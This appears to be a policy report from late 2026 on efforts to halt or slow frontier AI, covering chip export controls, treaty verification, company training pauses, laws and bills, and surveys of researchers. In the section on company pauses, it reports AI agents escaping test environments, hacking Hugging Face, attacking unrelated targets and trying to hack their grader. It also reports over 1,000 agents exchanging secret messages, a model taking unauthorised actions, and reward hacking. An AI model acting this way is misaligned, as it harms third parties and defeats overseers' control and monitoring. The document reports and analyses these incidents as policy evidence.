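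Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three other things that helped them: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rented in data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. MIRI's researchers guess that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. The rented capacity may be larger. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, China has remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three routes.

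This suggests that refusing to sell chips to a determined rival may not be enough to stop it. The problem is smaller for a treaty, because much of the renting was legal and a treaty could put the rented chips under inspection. A follower can also copy the leader. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers might catch up within a year, but their progress would probably slow after that because they would have no better model to distil.

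Export controls on chips have made a future treaty harder to enforce in one way. They give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and inspectors would have to watch each new chip factory.

### Secret sites, surveillance and cheaper methods

At the chip speeds in the MIRI draft, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Smugglers may already have taken at least ten times that many chips into China. A single site with 10,000 H100s would need at least 7 megawatts, and MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find it. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would be much harder to find, though training across them would be less efficient. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden buildings. Tracking is sensible for new chips but does little about those already missing.

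A hidden project would still be risky. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so it would need a secret supply of new ones, and its staff would have to keep quiet. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for years, so it would be rash to count on a leak. Inspection can make cheating slower and riskier, though it can't prove that nobody is cheating. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a one-month run would take over eight years.

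Critics also worry about surveillance. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought a far-reaching surveillance network would face major political resistance, and that the need for one depended on how easily people could develop general AI in secret. MIRI's researchers accept that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers, but they consider the alternative worse. If a private company built a superintelligence it could control, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would have unrivalled power. This argument will persuade only people who think such a system is a real prospect.

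Inspectors can concentrate on data centres and leave ordinary people's computers alone, but only while dangerous training needs a lot of chips. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, home computers would eventually be enough. MIRI's researchers say it would be wrong to monitor those, and they want to restrict research partly to avoid reaching that point. Someone who supports a long halt but opposes mass surveillance therefore has a strong reason to accept limits on research, even though these limits are also a serious intrusion.

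A different kind of AI might undermine the treaty sooner. People learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. A few researchers with ordinary computers could look for them, and MIRI's researchers concede that finding them would make the chip limits ineffective. MIRI's researchers would extend the research restrictions to any approach that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, but inspectors would have to recognise the approach before it succeeded. Still, people have been looking for such methods for decades, and the biggest recent advances have needed enormous amounts of computing power. The possibility is therefore a weaker objection to a ten-year halt than to a permanent one.

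### How a halt might end

A conditional pause needs a condition for ending it, and past treaties offer little guidance on how to set one. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified what would have to be achieved before the whole agreement ended. They mainly set out how a member could leave.

A fixed end date for a halt is easy to check but has no connection with safety, and developers could spend the halt preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is also a poor test, because the restricted models might be harmless even if more powerful ones would not be, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could deliberately cause an accident. Finke thinks progress in safety research and social preparation would be a more accurate guide, but experts do not agree on how much progress would be enough.

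Finke therefore recommends starting a halt before anyone has settled how to end it. The limits would last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, and be acceptable to the members. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

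The MIRI draft, by contrast, has no end date. Governments would probably be more willing to sign Finke's version because they would give up less, but they could also get out of it more easily. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the five years to run out.

Finke also assumes that the agreement limits only the computing power used in training, and acknowledges that this would not pause progress by itself. If methods improved threefold a year, the members would have to cut the limit to 1/243 of its original level over the five years to keep AI from improving.

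## What AI companies have done to slow themselves

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei described slowing down as something all the leading companies would have to do together. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had each interrupted some of its training without an agreement to do so.

Amodei sounded fairly resigned at first. He wrote in an essay the week after Davos, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". On June 4, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company had in mind a global mechanism loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range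 nuclear missiles. All the leading developers would have to join and credibly show that they had slowed. Anthropic gave few details and promised only to spend the coming months discussing the idea with governments, researchers and rivals.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree to it.

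### Stopping after accidents

In July, several OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Some of its largest runs were still on hold in mid-August while it added new controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

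Both companies partly blamed reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in response, OpenAI added monitoring tools that are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. It also reports that Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment.

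OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September too, after an agent escaped from another test environment. These were real interruptions, but they were meant to fix a fault and involved no commitment to slow development.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In his September essay, Amodei argued more broadly that companies should slow down even when nothing has just gone wrong. One of his two reasons was that recursive self-improvement had recently sped up AI development. He thought that this process, if unrestrained, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

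The other reason was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, since milder versions had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

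The botnet is a forecast, and it assumes that AI will become more capable without becoming better aligned. Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to investigate, concluded that the agents were trying to get a high score and had no longer-term scheme. That makes the incident less sinister, but a swarm of agents pursuing a score could still do enormous damage.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

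1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

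He explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one. He wrote that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but a pause has other uses. Governments could have spent the time negotiating, or developing the secure chips that inspectors still lack. Those tasks take years and don't depend much on how capable the models are.

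### How six weeks became three days

On November 30, Anthropic went further and put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and the company would extend the delay if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into making later models more capable.

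Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The group estimates such effects by simulating AI progress with and without a restriction and comparing when AI reaches certain milestones. The inputs are very uncertain, so the results vary widely, and the group reports the median. Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low.

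Six weeks shrinks so much because Anthropic delayed a training run and carried on with research. Its staff can still run small experiments, improve their methods and give existing models more reinforcement learning. What they lose is the help the new model would have given them. Suppose that it would have made their research 6% faster. Working without it for 42 days then costs

42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

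of progress. The 6% is invented, and the simulation is far more complicated than this, but the sum shows why the answer can be so small. It also shows what could make it larger. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the same sum would give 42 days, the full length of the delay.

The January run will also benefit from whatever researchers learn in the meantime. If methods improve threefold a year, six weeks of improvement lets Anthropic get about 13% more out of the same chips.

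A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the feedback from each new model to the research behind the next one. Lifland's group estimates the waiting period's effect on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait before a new model is used for AI research | Delay to automating AI research | Delay to automating white-collar work |
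|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are also medians, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised only a trial of the shorter wait.

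### A limit on how well models predict text

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

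Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. A model in pretraining gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that really came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over many fragments, and

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/8 in another, its average loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given four options equal probability each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

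A perplexity limit has one big advantage over a compute limit. As methods improve, developers can train more capable models within the same compute limit, whereas a perplexity limit applies to the result, however little compute it took. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus making much the same point.

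But perplexity is hard to compare across companies, because they split text into fragments differently and use different data. It also doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came almost three years apart, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed nearly all the progress between them.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, and raised three objections to relying on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

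- **It ignores reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **It is easy to game.** A developer could alter its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost.
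- **It could make AI less safe.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had suggested using other measurements alongside loss, so the two disagree less than the list of objections suggests. Developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be, but they can test its finished abilities only once it exists, when they can only decide what to let it do.

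More importantly, OpenAI's proposal for a moving limit did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a moving limit is still a limit, but nobody can break a limit that has no number. Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

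### Too convenient, or too little

Some critics think these calls mainly serve the companies. Anthropic's June statement came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and Giansiracusa did not consider the statement "a genuine call to slow down". David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning using fear to win rules that only a company like Anthropic could easily meet. Sacks also thinks a licensing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China.

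Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Kahn reports that he pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. That answers part of the charge, though a frontier company could still gain from rules that restrict its closest rivals. The charge applies less to the training delay, which restricted only Anthropic.

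Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether the delay was also convenient because Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators with proper access could settle the question, which is a good argument for Amodei's first step.

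Other critics want much more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions". Lifland wants AI research itself to pause. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026) attacks Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company with good safety practices pushes others to copy them. Amodei says that when candidates tell rival companies they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, the rivals become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate, and that by racing to superintelligence it also induces others to race.

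Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. RogerDearnaley, another of StanislavKrym's readers, illustrated this position with rough numbers. If Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it moves quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, it should expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can use it, and they can't all be right about who is more trustworthy.

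### What a voluntary stop can prove

Giansiracusa's "zero chance" was too strong. Within three months of the June statement, two of the leading developers had halted some of their training, and neither collapsed nor fell behind. When Anthropic delayed a release in November, its shares rose about 7% at the market's opening that day, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence, especially since there were rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking, but it counts against the idea that shareholders will never tolerate any delay.

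How much more the delay proves depends on how much Anthropic gave up. If six weeks was as large a sacrifice as Amodei says, Anthropic resisted strong commercial pressure without any promise from its rivals. If the delay set research back by only two or three days, almost any company could have done the same. Both may be true, because customers care when a product is released, while the danger depends more on how fast research moves. A developer that stopped its capabilities research for six months while its rivals continued would provide far better evidence, but none has tried this.

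None of these decisions bound Google DeepMind, Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic can each reverse their own. The companies can't turn them into a common rule entirely without help. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The legal problem is presumably that competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product.

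## What governments have restricted and what they have refused to restrict

No law in force limits general AI as such. Most laws on frontier models only make companies publish information or report accidents, though a few let officials keep a model off the market. US and British legislators have proposed stopping some development, but both governments oppose this.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | The most it could do to a frontier developer |
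|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Require disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Require disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Require yearly audits, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In force since 2024, in stages | Take a model off the European market |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Keep a model from the Chinese public |
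| Sanders–Casar bill (US) | Proposed | Halt development |
| Sobel bill (UK) | Proposed | Halt development |

### Disclosure and audits

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for testing for and managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours. Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation, according to the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered. Illinois will also require annual independent audits, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

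These laws could indirectly slow AI development. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, and some companies have promised to stop if their models become too dangerous. A September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" and Anthropic's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling" of new models. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law only weakly binds companies to these promises.

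Legislators in California and New York first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047 would have banned companies from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and required them to be able to shut it down. It passed both houses comfortably in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators brought it closer to California's milder law, and the ban was removed. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes a wider retreat by state legislators after governors derailed broad AI bills they considered too onerous for the industry.

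### Powers to block a release

The EU AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most powerful models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties by fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and ordering it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed postponing separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but those rules have little effect on how fast anyone develops general AI.

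China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. Officials pay close attention to whether a service produces politically forbidden content. The rules exempt research and any system that the Chinese public can't use.

Blocking releases is a weak way to slow recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model in its own research without selling it. The European law also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the gaps in the law include poor controls on training and internal use. A block on sales could still slow development by cutting off the revenue that pays for the next model, but only if it covered a large enough market.

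Amodei proposed in June that the United States regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the model's deployment. Officials would learn from the automated research tests when a model was about to speed up AI development, but blocking deployment might not stop the company from using the model privately. Amodei thinks stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

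### Bills to stop development

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the ban he and Casar propose, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what they call the "corporate death penalty".

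The Sanders–Casar bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Existing models can deceive people, so the ban's scope would depend largely on how the new department interpreted the deception clause. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

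The bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it on September 23, and Cappelletti reports that the Republican-controlled Congress has struggled to agree on much less sweeping rules. An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause the construction of AI data centres to give Congress time to write safeguards (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). The far milder Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would have a federal agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that these guidelines would be voluntary.

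In Britain, Sobel's bill would ban AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. This wording concerns what a system could do to a government, whereas the American bill would also cover AI that only matched human abilities. The British bill might therefore allow a company to build general AI if it could show that the system had no such power. The bill would also restrict the precursors of superintelligence, create criminal offences, and require the government to seek a global ban.

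More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. Stan reports that Sobel introduced it under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and that its second reading was set for November 13. Such bills rarely become law without the government's help. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an amendment, also proposed by Sobel, that could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

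### The White House

In the autumn of 2026, President Trump's language about AI risk changed more than his policy did. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). A week later he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He used "superintelligence" simply to mean AI, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

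In October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He now accepts that AI has dangers that need managing, which leaves room for testing or security rules, but nothing he has said suggests he would accept a limit on how capable American AI can become.

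The Trump administration has also removed rules and tried to prevent new ones. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In December 2025, he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some funding from states that kept them. But Amodei credits a later Trump order with moving "incrementally" towards a greater role for government.

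Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every move to override state AI laws since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase a state's laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

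The fight over these state laws matters less to halting AI development than its intensity suggests, because the laws don't cap development. But if Congress removed them without a replacement, the federal government would lose a source of reports about dangerous incidents, and those reports could be evidence for a stronger law.

### China

Chinese officials have used some of the strongest language about losing control of AI. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on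 superintelligence* (2026).

An essay in a party journal can signal what officials are allowed to worry about, but it isn't policy. China's policy so far is to regulate AI while spreading it quickly. On November 3, the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These measures could eventually cover training as well as public release, though the agency did not propose a limit on capability.

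In October, China also proposed controlling exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the rules as part of the contest with America. The rules would affect who gets Chinese technology but leave Chinese developers free to improve it.

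Beijing did not welcome Amodei's September essay. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The reply is understandable, since Amodei had asked democracies to coordinate first and bring in authoritarian countries later. It is weak evidence of how China would respond to an American offer to stop together.

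### Britain and the United Nations

The British government argues mainly that a country its size can't stop AI. On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He also opposed a legal requirement to test models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials fear that a new regulator could lead the UK AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models, which the companies give voluntarily.

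Reynolds is right that a British ban would not stop American or Chinese companies from building general AI. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and might have to move some of its research. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the parliamentary committee on business and trade, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A company would probably accept modest testing rules to keep its British customers, but it might well withdraw a product if the rules were expensive enough, and a government can demand less before that happens if its market is small.

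Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported in September that the government was exploring measures narrower than a ban to address national security risks. The supporters of Sobel's bill want the government to pursue a treaty through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and the committee has begun collecting evidence on a global convention. Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because superintelligence beyond human control would take away their sovereignty. His argument is persuasive about uncontrollable AI, but a government that expects to control its own superintelligence has no reason to accept it.

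The United Nations has not adopted a halt either. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence and a yearly dialogue for governments to discuss it, but neither has the power to restrict anyone.

### What moves regulators

Officials almost always cite rivalry and growth when they explain why they leave AI development alone. Trump fears losing to China, and Reynolds fears losing access to what the Americans build. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in September that Britain must not watch "the next technological revolution happen elsewhere" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). Based on OECD estimates, the committee says AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on general-purpose models in the EU AI Act with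 codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral.

Rivalry can also be a reason to negotiate. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Casar said some people in the technology industry opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders and Casar's bill would make it official policy to pursue such an agreement, but its domestic pause wouldn't depend on reaching one.

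Companies also spend heavily to influence the rules. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for his company's proposals on testing and job losses. It is hard to tell how many votes this money has changed, but it has probably narrowed the debate, because the largest sums on both sides support some form of continued development and hardly any corporate money supports a ban.

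Accidents have the opposite effect. Narayan issued a statement in response to the summer's incidents, and Sanders and Casar cited them when they announced their bill. In the press release, they emphasized that OpenAI took two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 agents were exchanging secret messages.

Governments and legislators drew very different conclusions from these incidents. Narayan said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them, and announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats, the other on responding to rogue agents. Sanders concluded that companies were losing control and that development should stop. Narayan's diagnosis is plausible for each incident, but it assumes that developers will keep using good security as the models improve. Narayan also acknowledged that the organisations affected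 had met their countries' cybersecurity standards, which suggests that ordinary defences may not be enough.

### Whether governments lead or follow

Governments have mostly followed campaigners and researchers. The campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill and published the letter supporting it. In August, after the summer's first incidents and the publication of *Pacing the Frontier*, Sanders asked companies to pause AI development, as Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported. In both countries, individual legislators took up existing demands, and the executive then declined to support them.

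This delay has a structural cause, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Governments could easily control a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to control. Amodei used this argument to defend disclosure laws, which were meant to gather evidence for more precise rules later. The approach works if the evidence arrives while governments can still act on it, and he now worries that they are at least a year behind.

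The EU is only a partial exception. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, but that draft focused on particular uses, such as hiring and policing. European legislators added most of the rules on powerful general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out.

A better example of foresight is the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it for British scientists in 1984, and researchers only came close to it in 2016. According to Westminster Brief, one peer noted in a House of Lords debate on superintelligence that the committee's work had helped set a global standard long before the science reached that point. Still, the government had set up the committee after the birth of the first IVF baby. The limit stopped nothing that anyone could then do, whereas a limit on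 general AI would immediately cost some of the world's largest companies a great deal of money.

Governments with an expert body can also strengthen opposition that began elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. The institute is not a regulator and has not asked for a halt, but campaigners can cite such a result with more authority than their own forecasts.

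China's government depends less on outside campaigns and can act abruptly. In 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online gaming a week, at considerable cost to its technology companies. If its leaders decided that AI was getting out of control, they could probably restrict domestic developers faster than Congress could. In August 2025, however, they set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

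## Opposition among AI researchers and other expert critics

More than half of the AI researchers who answered a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This is remarkable because their careers depend on the field. But "slowing or stopping" includes both people who would be content with a slower pace and people who want permanent prevention, and the result describes only the researchers who replied.

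A survey's result can depend heavily on who replies. Suppose that 100 out of 300 researchers want a slowdown, and that they are twice as likely as the others to answer. If 20 of them reply, along with 20 of the other 200, half the replies will favour a slowdown, although only a third of the researchers do. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real because most researchers ignore surveys like these.

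### What the larger surveys found

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 replies, or 4.3% of those invited. Their stated response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion inside frontier developers. It also took place two years before the accidents of summer 2026.

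These researchers were mostly optimistic, and only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Researchers can disagree with that statement without wanting a halt, as Amodei presumably would.

A better question would let people choose between delay and prevention. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did this by asking when "we should build AGI", with answers ranging from "never" through "eventually, but not soon" to "as fast as possible", according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). But the survey's response rate was only 10% from 1,090 invitations, so each of the roughly 110 respondents accounts for nearly a percentage point of the results.

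O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers whether general AI was inevitable, without defining the term or giving a date, and 51% agreed while 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but they were also more likely to name extinction or loss of control as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed).

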